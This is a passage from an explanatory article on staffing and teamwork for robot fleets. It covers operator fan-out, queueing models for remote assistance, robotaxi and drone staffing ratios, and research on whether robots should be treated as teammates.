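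In the other OFFSET team, one person directed 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground, by sketching gestures on a map. Taranta and colleagues describe five roles in that team. A commander made the plan, an operator turned it into orders for the swarm, an engineer looked after the network and any faulty vehicles, and a field officer and support crew handled the rest. The team chose these roles partly by finding out how much one person could handle without being overloaded. The operator could direct 174 vehicles because other people planned the mission and repaired the robots.

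The exercises show that one trained person can launch and redirect a swarm of around ninety real vehicles, mostly without becoming overloaded, as long as software chooses the vehicles and steers them. People who direct each robot separately manage only a dozen or so. Both commanders had worked on the project for four years and helped develop the system, so a newly trained soldier might do worse.

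Fan-out counts only robots that stay effective, so the exercises don't establish a fan-out of 100. Adams and colleagues measured the commander's workload but did not compare what swarms of different sizes achieved. Fifty vehicles might have found as much as ninety, with fewer blocking the launch area.

### Four robots underground

Another DARPA competition, the Subterranean Challenge, used much smaller teams of robots. They had an hour to explore a course of tunnels, caves and urban passages and find objects such as backpacks and mobile phones. Only one person, the supervisor, could communicate with them. Radio contact was unreliable, so the robots had to be able to carry on alone.

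Biggie, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments*, describe the team that came third in the final. It used two wheeled robots and two four-legged ones, which chose their own routes and shared maps when they were in range. After launching them, the supervisor took over the steering only five times:

| Robot's situation | Time spent steering | Result |
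|---|---|---|
| Entrance to a narrow cave passage | 4 min 0 s | 2 objects |
| Fog in a tunnel | 9 min 58 s | 6 objects |
| Near the course exit | 24 s | Robot turned back into the course |
| Top of a staircase | 3 min 20 s | Failed, because the radio link kept dropping |
| Near the course exit | 21 s | Robot turned back into the course |

The supervisor's five interventions took 18 minutes of the hour, and two of them led to 8 of the 18 objects the team scored. The robot in the fog could not plan a way through, so the supervisor drove it through by watching compressed video, then let it explore by itself again. It found six objects in the area beyond. In cases like this, the value of an interaction depends little on how long the robot has been neglected. Without the supervisor, the robot would never have reached that part of the course, however long its neglect time.

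Besides steering the robots, the supervisor checked their reports, corrected the positions of two objects and spotted five more on video that the robots had failed to recognise. Three other objects went unscored because the supervisor was too busy to notice them in the information the robots sent back.

Fan-out calculated from steering alone would miss this work. The four robots ran for a combined total of about 176 minutes (two broke down before the end), and the supervisor steered them for 18 of those minutes. Each running robot therefore took about a tenth of the supervisor's time, which gives a fan-out of about ten. Yet Biggie and colleagues limited the team to four so that the supervisor could follow the information from all of them and deal with problems properly. Even four robots produced more information than one person could check.

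*Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues, 2022) describes another team in the competition, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The team tested up to 11 vehicles but preferred to use six at most, partly to limit the supervisor's workload and partly because more robots would have overloaded the radio network. Four helpers could prepare the robots but had no access to the robots' data or controls.

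Setup work grows in proportion to the number of robots, since each one has to be switched on, checked and sent in. Setting up four robots involved about 60 tasks. The team wrote a program called Copilot to schedule these tasks and carry out many of them. In earlier runs without Copilot, the team needed more than five and a half minutes to send in each robot. With Copilot and a new display, the team once sent in all six robots in that time.

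An early version of Copilot saved the supervisor from remembering tasks, but it required so many confirmations that it became another thing to attend to. It reduced the supervisor's work only after the engineers automated whole tasks.

The team also redesigned the screen for checking reports of possible objects, aiming to cut the time per report from about 90 seconds to 15. They used the time saved to check more reports rather than to run more robots. They had the robots report less certain detections, and the supervisor checked nearly six times as many reports in the same total time.

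## How many people do working fleets need?

A company with 120 robots has to decide how many operators to employ, and whether to assign each operator her own robots or have all the operators answer calls from the whole fleet.

### Separate queues or a shared one

Suppose that each of the 120 robots needs one minute of help about once an hour. The fan-out formula gives 60 robots per operator, or two operators for the fleet. Those two would be busy every minute of the day, with no time to clear the backlog when several robots needed help at once.

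With three operators and 40 robots each, an operator gets two calls every three minutes and is busy two-thirds of the time. If she can finish μ calls a minute and receives λ, the mean wait before she answers is

W = (λ/μ) / (μ − λ) = (2/3) / (1 − 2/3) = 2 minutes

If the operators share one queue, a robot waits only when all three are busy. Telephone engineers worked out the probability of this, C, a century ago. For c operators and a workload of a = λ/μ, where λ now counts calls from the whole fleet,

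C = B / (Σ(k = 0 to c − 1) aᵏ/k! + B), with B = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a)

W = C / (cμ − λ)

Here a is 2 and c is 3, so C is 4/9 and the mean wait is 0.44 minutes, or about 27 seconds.

| Arrangement | Time each operator is busy | Calls that have to wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three operators, 40 robots each | 67% | 67% | 2 min |
| Four operators, 30 robots each | 50% | 50% | 1 min |
| Three operators, shared queue | 67% | 44% | 27 s |
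| Four operators, shared queue | 50% | 17% | 5 s |

Sharing the queue shortens the wait more than hiring a fourth operator does, because no operator sits idle while a robot waits for another operator.

Gao, Cummings and Solovey, in *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, cite a proof that a shared queue always has the shorter mean wait if calls arrive randomly and independently, operators are equally fast, and call lengths follow an exponential distribution, with many short calls and a few long ones. They add that pooling may not help when these conditions don't hold. If every call took exactly one minute, the wait with 40 robots per operator would be one minute instead of two. Independence is the riskiest assumption, since a storm or a network failure can make half the fleet call at once.

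Large pools of operators are also more efficient than small ones. With 1,200 robots of the same kind, 24 operators would keep the mean wait at about five seconds, so each could cover 50 robots instead of 30. A robots-per-operator ratio from a large fleet is therefore too optimistic for a small one.

Operators who share a pool of robots lose their knowledge of particular ones. An operator with her own 40 may remember that one has a sticking wheel and where it was going, but in a pool the next call can come from any of 120. Wang, Lewis and Chien, in *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams*, count this lost situation awareness as a drawback of sharing. In the example, if catching up adds 16 seconds to each one-minute call, the pooled wait rises from 27 seconds to about two minutes, which eliminates the advantage of pooling.

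### What happened when pairs shared robots

Experiments have shown a much smaller benefit from sharing robots than the queue formula predicts. Lee and colleagues had pairs of people search a simulated building with 24 robots, which they guided by waypoints. Pairs in which each person controlled 12 robots covered slightly more ground than pairs who shared all 24, as call-centre staff share incoming calls, and neither group found more victims.

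One reason may be that the robots did not signal when they needed help, so pooling meant each operator had to check 24 robots instead of 12. Wang and colleagues, who used the same robots, expect pooling to help more once robots can report their own problems.

In their own experiment, each of 30 pairs of operators shared 24 robots and could organise themselves as they liked. Half the pairs had robots that chose their own routes, and the other half had to set waypoints. The pairs who set waypoints never gave an order to an average of four of their robots.

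| How the pair worked | Robots chose routes | People set waypoints |
|---|---|---|
| Both controlled all the robots | 8 pairs | 3 pairs |
| Each took some of the robots | 3 pairs | 9 pairs |
| Mixture of the two | 4 pairs | 3 pairs |

Pairs who controlled all the robots together found more victims and marked their positions more accurately than pairs who divided the robots. They also let more victims pass through a camera's view unmarked. But most of the pairs who shared had self-navigating robots, which raised the average number of victims found from 12.3 to 15.9 by covering more ground. Pairs who shared still found more victims per area searched after the analysis accounted for robot type. However, the pairs chose their own arrangement, so the more capable ones may have been more willing to share.

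Gao and colleagues assigned 24 pairs, mostly strangers, to supervise 24 robots each, either as a shared pool or in two fixed halves. A simulation of the teams matched the results significantly better once it included backup, which means helping a teammate who is behind or correcting her mistakes. Pooled pairs could back each other up more easily, because in the other teams neither person could take over the other's robots or see their video. But talking takes time, and earlier research that Gao and colleagues cite found that backup can do harm when both people are equally busy and the helper neglects her own work.

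Warehouses face a similar choice with workers who walk between shelves and load mobile robots. INFORMS's *Finding the Best Ways for Humans and Robots to Work Together* (2026) reports research in which workers who switched among several robots were more productive, under many realistic conditions, than workers who stayed with one. Workers can easily see what a robot beside a shelf needs, so switching takes less effort there than in a control room.

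### Operators with time to spare

Keeping operators idle a third of the time shortens the waits for an operator. It may also let operators get more out of each robot.

In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo had 48 people look for explosives in a simulated town, 16 of them alone and 32 in pairs. Everyone had six robots for finding bombs, and some had another eight for clearing mines. With both kinds of robot, people working alone cleared an average of 28 mines in 20 minutes and pairs cleared 30.5, so the second person added little. The easy mines near the doors were cleared first, and those left were harder to find and mattered less.

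The work did become easier in pairs. Each person ran over 35 percent fewer robots than people working alone. With both kinds of robot, people in pairs answered 42 percent more questions from a simulated commander and reported 27 percent less time pressure. Pairs tended to clear more mines when they divided the mine-clearing robots less evenly, with one person taking most of them. The correlation was 0.89, but only 16 pairs took part across the two versions of the task, so the exact figure is unreliable.

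To estimate how much spare time might help in a busier task, Whetten and colleagues simulated an operator who can handle ten robots. When she has fewer, she uses most of her free time to attend to them before their performance falls to the accepted minimum. Total output was highest with five robots, which left half her capacity free. With ten, she could only just keep up, and the robots produced less in total. Two operators with five robots each also outperformed one with ten, even after a 20 percent deduction for coordination.

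The figure of one half depends heavily on the simulation's settings. In its formulas, when one operator runs ten robots, each robot works at only a tenth of its maximum performance, so extra attention can improve it a great deal. A robot already working at full performance would gain nothing from another visit. The simulation also leaves out the time an operator needs to switch between robots. Putting two people in charge of ten robots doubles the wage bill, which makes sense only if the additional work the robots do is worth the extra wages.

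Coordination overhead is also unlikely to stay at 20 percent as crews grow, since the number of pairs grows faster than the number of people, just as it does with robots. *Evaluating the Effects of Task Load, Crew Size, and Work Design* (2025) uses a desktop simulation of remotely piloted aircraft to study how the work gets harder when several operators have to coordinate several aircraft.

### The smallest safe crew

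Jobs that have to happen at the same moment need separate people, however little time each job takes. Robin Murphy, the rescue-robot researcher, and Jennifer Burke proposed that a safe crew has one person for each vehicle, one for each payload, such as a camera, and one more for safety. By that count, a single robot with one camera needs three people. Whetten and colleagues cite their field research for crews of two or three people per robot.

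By this count, no fleet could have more robots than people. That is reasonable for robots that people steer by hand through rubble, because the driver is watching a screen and can't see a wall about to fall on her. Once software does the driving, the argument for one person per vehicle weakens, but somebody still has to watch for danger around the crew.

*Best Practices In Human Operation Of Robotic/Unmanned Vehicles* (Fincannon, Jentsch and colleagues, 2013) also starts with the people, recommending a team of highly capable operators with distinct roles. It recommends adding vehicles to gain new capabilities and reliable autonomy. Fan-out limits how many robots each operator can control, and safe operation requires a minimum crew, so a fleet needs the larger of the two resulting staff numbers.

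### Robotaxis

Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) gives the clearest public staffing figure for robotaxis. In February 2026, the company had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent.

That month, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. Aurora (2026) and the six others described in their replies how they organise the work. According to Waymo's reply, agents don't watch particular cars. When a situation is unclear, the car sends a request, and software passes it to a free agent certified for that kind of question. The agent usually spends only seconds on it before returning to the pool. Most of the time, the car solves the problem before anyone answers, and it can reject the advice it gets.

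The ratio of 43 compares the whole fleet with the agents at their desks, but not every car is on the road and no agent works all week. Other ways of counting give much lower numbers:

| What is compared | Vehicles per agent |
|---|---|
| Whole fleet and agents on duty | 43 |
| Cars moving at an average moment and agents on duty | about 23 |
| Whole fleet and agents employed | about 10 |

The middle row uses the four million miles that Waymo's cars drive each week and assumes an average speed of 15 miles an hour. The last row assumes that each person works 40 hours a week, so staffing one desk day and night takes 4.2 people. Neither assumption comes from Waymo.

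The 70 agents include the team that handles collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing, but not the mechanics, cleaners, depot staff or test drivers. Waymo describes remote agents as a relatively small part of the staff who support its fleet.

Even if all 70 agents were busy all the time, they could give each vehicle only 84 seconds of help an hour on average. How much of that time the cars use is unknown. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in. Without the number and length of calls, outsiders can't work out the fan-out or tell how close the pool is to being overwhelmed.

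Some companies offered trends instead. Waymo says requests per mile have fallen. Motional says unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 percent. This suggests its cars have become better at getting round obstacles, but the change in share doesn't show whether total remote interactions have fallen.

How much a long queue matters depends on what a vehicle does while it waits. Aurora's driverless trucks are designed to carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway, if nobody answers them. Zoox tracks how busy its remote staff are and can bring in more people, move calls to another centre or take robotaxis out of service. Tesla also queues requests, but as a last resort its operators can drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles an hour. An operator who is driving can't answer other requests, so even rare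 cases use up capacity.

Adding remote agents shortens the wait for an answer but does not prevent wrong answers. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, a federal investigation found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

Ratios may also reflect the law. According to Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three robotaxis, out of concern for road safety and taxi drivers' jobs. They have since loosened the rule. An operator limited to three cars by such a rule may have been able to handle many more.

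### Delivery drones

In the United States, section 107.35 of the federal aviation rules prohibited one person from operating more than one small commercial drone at once, according to ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022). ASSURE is a group of universities that researches drones for the Federal Aviation Administration, and the study was meant to help the agency decide how to change the rule.

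The researchers worked with two scenarios. In one, a single supervisor in an office oversees up to 100 identical delivery drones, each on its own trip. In the other, the supervisor oversees at most 11 drones of different kinds, which work together to light controlled fires along a ridge. The limit is lower in the second scenario partly because the drones depend on one another and the conditions are harder.

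Neither number describes a working fleet. The delivery scenario deals mainly with drones already on their way and largely leaves out the people who load, launch and repair them. It was also based on limited evidence. ASSURE reviewed about 100 publications and found no field studies in which people supervised real aircraft on the kinds of missions companies were planning. The experiments were mostly simulations, with groups of two to twenty vehicles.

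### Hospital robots

A hospital delivery robot may have nobody supervising it from a screen and still depend on several people. Nurses, laboratory staff and transporters (workers who carry things around the hospital by hand) have to load it, take its deliveries and, after some trips, clean it. A count of robot operators would not include any of these people.

*When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (Siwek and Świetlicka, 2026) estimates how much staff time two robots would take. It uses a simulation built from 33,079 recorded transport requests at the university hospital in Freiburg, Germany. For each request, a dispatching program sent either a robot or a person, depending on which it predicted would cause less overall delay.

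The program sent robots on only 2.6 trips a day, and each trip needed about 2.5 calls to staff. The robots saved 12 minutes of staff time a day, net of the time staff spent helping them, in a hospital whose transporters worked a total of 496 hours a day. Using robots for about 41 trips a day saved 205 minutes but nearly doubled the average urgency-weighted delay compared with using people alone.

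The robot trips were also badly timed. Where transporters helped with the handovers, 46 percent of robot trips began when no transporter was free, compared with 18 percent when the program picked trips at random. The program tended to use robots when many deliveries were waiting, which was also when the people who had to load the robots were busiest. On average, a robot waited more than six minutes for someone to come. The queue formula would underestimate these waits because it assumes that calls arrive regardless of how busy the staff are.

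Siwek and Świetlicka then let the program send a robot only if someone appeared to be free at both ends of the delivery. Calls to staff fell from 6.5 to 3.6 a day and deliveries became more punctual, mostly because the program used robots about half as often. People working without robots were still slightly more punctual.

Even the 12 minutes may overstate the benefit. In the version where transporters did all the helping, robots nominally saved about five minutes a day, but the transporters lost as much time from their other duties as they did without robots. These results depend on assumed handling times and an assumed mix of urgent and routine deliveries, but they are consistent with a seven-month study on a real hospital ward that Siwek and Świetlicka cite. In that study, a delivery robot with a messaging app had no direct effect on how far nurses walked or how stressed they were.

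### A lunar rehearsal in a quarry

Field reports rarely include robot attention demand. *MOSAIC* (Oberacker, Richter and colleagues, 2026) gives it for a 40-minute trial in a wet Swiss quarry that stood in for the Moon. One operator supervised four robots that mapped the ground and examined rocks. The team had planned to use five, but water damaged one before the trial.

The robots worked autonomously for 86 percent of the time by the researchers' measure, which puts attention demand at 14 percent and fan-out at about seven. Yet with only four robots, the operator was busy 78 percent of the time:

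| Operator's activity | Share of the trial |
|---|---|
| Steering robots | 31.4% |
| Monitoring | 27.3% |
| Fixing problems | 19.5% |

The attention demand figure includes steering and fixing problems but not monitoring. Dividing all the operator's work among the four robots gives 19.6 percent each, or a fan-out of about five. Some of the monitoring was avoidable. The robot that could recognise rocks was damaged, so the operator had to mark targets by hand.

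The "single operator" also had help from geologists at another station, who studied the pictures and chose the exact spots for the instruments to examine, and from safety staff who stood near the robots. Oberacker and colleagues think 78 percent is too high for a long mission, since an operator needs to stay alert for failures. They recommend a second person just for steering and plan to run about ten robots with two or three operators. That would be three to five robots per operator, fewer than the seven that the attention demand figure implies.

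## What changes when a robot is treated as a teammate?

In a staffing calculation, the time the quarry operator spent marking rocks counts as workload, just like time spent freeing a stuck wheel. But deciding which rocks deserved a closer look was part of the trial's purpose. Researchers who describe robots as teammates think that designers who try to minimise interaction will remove useful work like this along with the chores.

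### What makes a machine a teammate

*Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) first distinguishes autonomy from automation to explain how a teammate differs from a tool. Automation does a narrow job that its designers programmed in advance, while autonomy can handle situations they did not foresee and has some authority to direct its own actions.

One example is a military pilot, who trusts the autopilot with her life and sets its heading much as she might choose a floor in a lift. She would probably recoil if an autonomous drone replaced her wingman on a dangerous mission. Both machines make sophisticated decisions, but she can easily check what the autopilot is doing. She would have to trust the drone to help her in situations nobody had specified.

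Autonomy alone doesn't make a machine a teammate. A warehouse cart may plan where to put stock and steer around people without having any working relationship with them. Lyons and colleagues list five essentials for a team of people and machines. The machine needs agency, meaning the ability and authority to decide when to act. It has to communicate, and its messages should let people understand what it intends to do. People and machine also need a shared mental model of the task and of who does what, and their work has to be interdependent.

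Lyons and colleagues also place the line between automation and autonomy "in the eye of the human beholder", because all machines follow algorithms. A machine could then count as a teammate because of how it works or because of how people see it. In one study they cite, about a third of workers considered an intelligent technology they used to be a teammate, but this doesn't show that the technology adjusted its work to theirs. The number of robots one person can run depends on how the machine works rather than how people see it.

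### Help that is needed and help that is merely useful

In *Coactive Design* (2014), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues treat interdependence as the basis of teamwork. They define it as the complementary relationships that people and machines rely on to manage dependencies in a joint activity. Some dependencies are hard, meaning the job can't go ahead unless they are met. For example, a robot that can't open doors needs somebody to open them. Others are soft, meaning the job could go ahead without help but goes better with it. For example, telling a colleague that it has started to rain is useful even if they could have managed without knowing.

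Lyons and colleagues describe a computer game in which two spaceships attack a fortress whose shield opens only while the fortress is firing. One ship has to act as bait so that the other can shoot, and neither can win alone. Asking how long the shooter can leave the bait unattended would make little sense.

Help can create new work too. A blind person relies on a guide dog to get around obstacles, but the dog then relies on the person to tell it where to go. Johnson and colleagues point out that the second dependency exists only because of the first. Similarly, a robot that can ask for advice needs someone to answer.

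In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, an earlier paper by the same group, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) apply this idea to the levels of automation. They note that the original ten-level scale described a single small decision, but engineers later applied it to whole systems. Almost any machine is fully autonomous if the task is small enough. The driverless cars in a 2007 race could find their way round a course but could not have fetched groceries.

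The scale also doesn't show what people lose when a machine moves up a level. Suppose a computer used to list its options and now chooses one itself. The operator saves the time it took to choose, but she no longer sees the options and can't point out a better one. Johnson and colleagues want designers to identify such losses before automating a step.

### Observability, predictability and directability

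*Coactive Design* sets out three requirements for teamwork. Observability means each party can see what it needs to know about the other's state and the task. Predictability means each can anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan around them. Directability means each can influence what the other does.

According to the glossary in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), the third requirement includes both influencing others and being open to their influence. For example, a robot directs its operator when it warns her about a weak floor.

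Johnson and colleagues used the three requirements in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 competition run by DARPA. Each team operated a simulated humanoid robot over a connection with a delay of at least half a second. One task was to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve.

The researchers broke the task into steps and asked who could do each one, how reliably, and who could help. Only the robot could keep its balance, because the delay meant the operator would react too late. Recognising the hose was easy for the operator and hard for the robot, so the researchers didn't write software for it. Either could position the robot's hand, but neither was fully reliable, so the researchers made both options available.

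The interface met each requirement in a different way:

- **Observability:** The robot's hand hid the hose from its own camera. The operator could look at a three-dimensional model of the scene from any angle, and changed the view an average of 34 times during the hose runs.
- **Predictability:** Before the robot moved its arm, a virtual arm showed where it would go. The virtual arm was green if the robot could reach the position and red if it couldn't.
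- **Directability:** The operator placed a virtual hose in the model to show the robot where the real one was. If the robot's estimate of its own position drifted, she dragged the virtual hose back into line.

The team first tried to automate grasping and lifting by replaying a recorded sequence of movements. This gave the operator nothing to do, but it failed repeatedly because the robot couldn't tell whether it had a good grip. Letting her watch each step helped, but the sequence still had to start again after a failure. In the final version, she could pause the sequence and change, repeat or skip a step.

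The operator used 50 of these sequences in the five hose runs of the competition. Half ran without her intervention, and she recovered from all eight that failed. She gave 99 percent of arm commands through the virtual arm and the rest by moving individual joints, but without the joint controls, the team would have failed three of the five runs.

The team came first with 52 points out of a possible 60, and the runner-up scored 39. This doesn't prove that the design method was responsible, since teams also differed in the skill of their operators and in their software. The winners, for example, had put a lot of effort into a reliable walking program. The competition shows that a robot can do better when a person can easily step in, but the winners had one operator for one robot, so it doesn't show how many such robots one person could run.

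### The argument against neglect time

The case against using neglect time to choose between designs has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Fan-out counts all interaction as a cost. Ten seconds spent answering a good question reduce it as much as ten seconds spent restarting a stalled robot.
2. In joint work, some interaction produces the result.
3. A design with a longer neglect time and a higher fan-out can therefore make a worse team.

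The second premise is clearly true of some robots. In the Subterranean Challenge, two periods of steering by the supervisor led the team to 8 of its 18 objects. Whether the conclusion matters in practice depends on how much the interaction adds and how many robots are available.

In one hypothetical design, a robot searching for survivors decides for itself whether a shape in the rubble is a person. In another, it sends pictures to the operator when it is unsure.

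| | Silent robot | Asking robot |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect time | 170 s | 50 s |
| Interaction time | 10 s | 10 s |
| Fan-out | 18 | 6 |
| Correct finds per robot per hour | 4 | 10 |
| Finds per hour with six robots | 24 | 60 |
| Finds per hour with as many robots as fan-out allows | 72 | 60 |

Six asking robots find as many survivors as fifteen silent ones. A rescue service that owns six robots should therefore choose the asking design, even though its fan-out is only a third as high, while a service that can afford eighteen should choose the silent design. Fan-out alone can't settle the choice because it doesn't measure how many survivors the robots find.

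With ten robots, the best choice is a mixture of four asking robots and six silent ones. An asking robot takes a sixth of the operator's time and a silent one takes an eighteenth, so this mixture fills her time exactly. It makes 64 finds an hour, compared with 40 for ten silent robots and 60 for six asking robots with four left in the van. A robot that can switch between asking and deciding for itself would therefore be more useful than either design, as long as software or the operator can tell when to switch.

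### What defenders of neglect time can reply

Olsen and Goodrich put task effectiveness first and never recommended fan-out as a goal in itself. Neglect time also depends on the minimum performance accepted. If the rescue service requires eight finds an hour from each robot, the silent robot never meets the standard, so its neglect time of 170 seconds is meaningless. That figure looks good only if the designer measures something easier, such as whether the robot is moving.

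This reply works when the benefit of an interaction appears in the robot's own performance, but less well when the benefit goes to someone else. Suppose a robot reports that a stairwell has collapsed, and the operator sends a human crew another way. The crew saves ten minutes, but the robot has found no more survivors than before. Its neglect curve doesn't include those ten minutes, so the designer has to measure what the whole team achieves.

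The defenders also reply that an operator's attention is limited even if the robot is called a teammate. Six robots that ask questions take up all of the operator's time, so a seventh would have to wait for an answer. Human colleagues need attention too, as the commanders of the hundred-robot swarm found. *Coactive Design* partly agrees, warning that too much information can be as harmful as too little.

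Olsen and Goodrich don't reject the team view either, and they differ from its proponents mainly over what to measure first. They co-wrote *Teamwork-Centered Autonomy for Extended Human-Agent Interaction in Space Applications* with Bradshaw, Acquisti, Johnson and colleagues. *Autonomy Reconsidered*, a later paper that Goodrich co-wrote, describes autonomy in terms of both what a robot can do and how far it relies on its relationship with a human partner.

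### An agent that needed no attention

In *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) tested whether an agent that can be left alone for longer makes a better partner. They asked 24 students to collect coloured blocks from nine rooms in a set order. Each student controlled one figure on the screen and directed a software agent that controlled another. The partners couldn't see each other and could see only the blocks in the room they were in.

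Each student worked with four versions of the agent, which the researchers ranked partly by neglect tolerance. The first needed an order for every action. The second combined some actions, such as going to a room and entering it. The third could search for a colour, choosing which rooms to visit. The fourth needed only one order at the start, so in principle the student could ignore it for the rest of the game. All four carried out their tasks without mistakes, but notified the student only when a task was complete.

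As the researchers had expected, the more independent versions took less work to manage but were harder to follow. The fourth version got in the student's way at doorways far more often than the others did. It was also almost the only one that wasted time holding a block of the same colour as the student's. Sixty-three percent of students said the team with the third version had performed best, and 17 percent chose the team with the fourth.

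The results for speed are much weaker. Average completion time was shortest with the third version, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). Johnson and colleagues point out that the most independent agent did not give the fastest time for 20 of the 24 students (83 percent), but we would expect 18 (75 percent) if there were no real difference between the four versions.

The experiment shows that an agent can need no attention and still get in its partner's way, a problem that neglect tolerance doesn't measure. It doesn't show that independence itself causes the trouble. The researchers had deliberately left out nearly all communication, so the fourth agent couldn't tell the student which block it was fetching. A short message might have prevented most of the duplicated work without making the agent less independent.

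People doing the same task talk a great deal. In *RT4T*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues describe a follow-up in which twelve people played in teams of two to eight and could speak freely. About 60 percent of what they said was progress reports and news about where blocks were, none of which they needed to finish the task. When the blocks had to arrive in a more complicated order, the players talked more, and progress reports became the most common kind of message. This suggests that people find such exchanges worthwhile, although the experiment didn't compare these teams with teams that kept quiet.

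### A software pilot in a crew of three

The fullest test of a machine in a human role comes from a project on drone crews. Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, used a simulator in which three crew members photograph ground targets. The navigator plans the route, the pilot flies the aircraft and the photographer works the camera. Before the crew can get a good picture, the navigator has to tell the pilot about the target, and the pilot and photographer then have to agree on height and speed. Afterwards, the photographer reports whether the picture is good.

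In the main experiment, ten crews had a software pilot built on ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking. It exchanged typed messages with its two human teammates. Another ten crews had a novice human pilot. In the last ten, the pilot was an experimenter who followed a script, asking for and passing on information at the right moments. Each crew flew five missions of up to 40 minutes.

| Average | Software pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
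|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Efficiency at targets | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Status updates within the crew | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |

Crews with the software pilot did about as well overall as crews of novices, and the difference between 293 and 249 was not statistically significant. But they were less efficient at the targets, where the three members had to work together most closely. Their scores also fell over the five missions. Only the crews with an expert pilot improved.

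The software pilot's main weakness was that it didn't anticipate what its teammates needed to know. Researchers call offering information unasked "pushing" and asking for it "pulling". Good crews mostly push, so their members don't have to stop and ask. Crews with the software pilot relied more on pulling and had to repeat their requests more often. They asked fewer questions than the human crews, but the number didn't fall with practice as it did in the human crews.

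In an earlier test without people, the software averaged 889 points as a pilot with simple programs as teammates, well above the novices' average. With human teammates it averaged 608. Technical faults made the software stop responding in four missions, which may explain part of the drop. It also struggled with free text, so the researchers gave people a template for their messages. Even so, the gap shows that testing software without people can be a misleading way to predict how it will perform in a team with them.

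Results from the expert crews support the claim that the benefits of interaction can outweigh the effort it takes. Their pilot followed a script for asking questions and passing on information, and these crews exchanged the most status updates and performed best. However, the expert pilot was also better at flying, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the conversation.

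Two related experiments used people in place of the software. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (2019) summarises all three. In the first, half of the 20 crews believed their pilot was a machine, though it was a randomly chosen participant. These crews liked the pilot more and found the work less demanding. But the belief alone apparently made them worse at teamwork, as they planned less and were less efficient at the targets.

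In the third experiment, a trained experimenter imitated a software pilot with a limited vocabulary. Twenty crews flew ten missions with various breakdowns, including a cyber-attack near the end of the last mission. Over time, people offered more information, asked for less and performed better. They coped best with display faults and poorly with the attack, in which the pilot flew to a dangerous place while claiming to be elsewhere. People can evidently learn to work around a partner's limits, but the pilot was a person following rules, so the experiment can't show how well real software would have performed.

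According to the same summary, crews with the software pilot timed their messages in rigid patterns, while novice crews followed hardly any pattern. The expert crews fell in between, with enough routine to be efficient and enough flexibility to deal with surprises.

*Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of research relevant to ships controlled from shore, reports the same weaknesses. Teams that include machines coordinate less well than human teams, find it harder to reorganise when something new happens, and score lower on shared awareness of the situation. This is only limited confirmation, since the review's comparison draws on studies of remotely piloted aircraft. The software pilot also predates today's language models, which understand free text far better. That would remove the need for message templates, but a machine also has to anticipate what a colleague will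 need.

Engineers have meanwhile begun to write teamwork into their specifications. Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, collected 361 requirements from standards, regulations and research papers, and sorted them into six groups:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Information sharing and awareness | The robot reports its status |
| Control and coordination | A person authorises a restart after a failure |
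| Communication and decision support | The robot suggests an action and explains why |
| Safety and risk mitigation | The robot enters a safe mode if it fails |
| Team performance monitoring | The system detects that the operator is tired |
| Team capabilities and authority | A person can always override the robot |

The scheme also covered 412 of 448 further requirements from other sources. Engineers can use it to check whether they have forgotten a requirement, but it doesn't show which requirements improve a team's work or how much of the operator's time each one takes. A status report and a request for a decision may both be good teamwork, but making the decision takes the operator longer than reading the report.

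### Is "teammate" the wrong word?

In their 2007 paper *Can Robots Be Teammates?*, Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass questioned the idea of treating robots as teammates. They compared robots with research findings on successful human teams and argued that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so people might distrust them and reject them as team members. Groom and Nass recommended looking for other ways to organise groups of people and robots.

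The evidence on whether people reject robot teammates is mixed. Lyons and colleagues cite research in which people trusted software agents less than human partners, but also a study in which people preferred robots from their own group to humans from another. The drone crews who liked their supposed machine pilot more also worked less well with it, so acceptance alone doesn't make a machine an effective teammate.

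The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the teammate metaphor. In *Human-Centered AI* (2022), he argues that designers who try to build an imitation colleague overlook what computers do differently from people, such as using advanced sensors and filling a screen with well-organised information. He prefers "supertools" that extend what people can do and leave them in control. He also wants responsibility to stay with people, which is harder if people call the machine a teammate.

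The worry about responsibility has some support. Lyons and colleagues report that people blame robots less than they blame human operators for errors, but blame a robot more as it becomes more autonomous. An operator with six robot "teammates" might come to feel responsible for only a small share of what happens. The requirements that Mavridou and colleagues collected partly guard against this by keeping final authority with people, but this helps little if the operator has no time to exercise that authority.

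Whether a robot is called a teammate matters less for its design than the dispute suggests. None of the three requirements in *Coactive Design* depends on a robot having a sense of self. The virtual arm that turns red and the movement sequence that the operator can edit would suit one of Shneiderman's supertools, although Johnson and colleagues built them to make the robot a better teammate.

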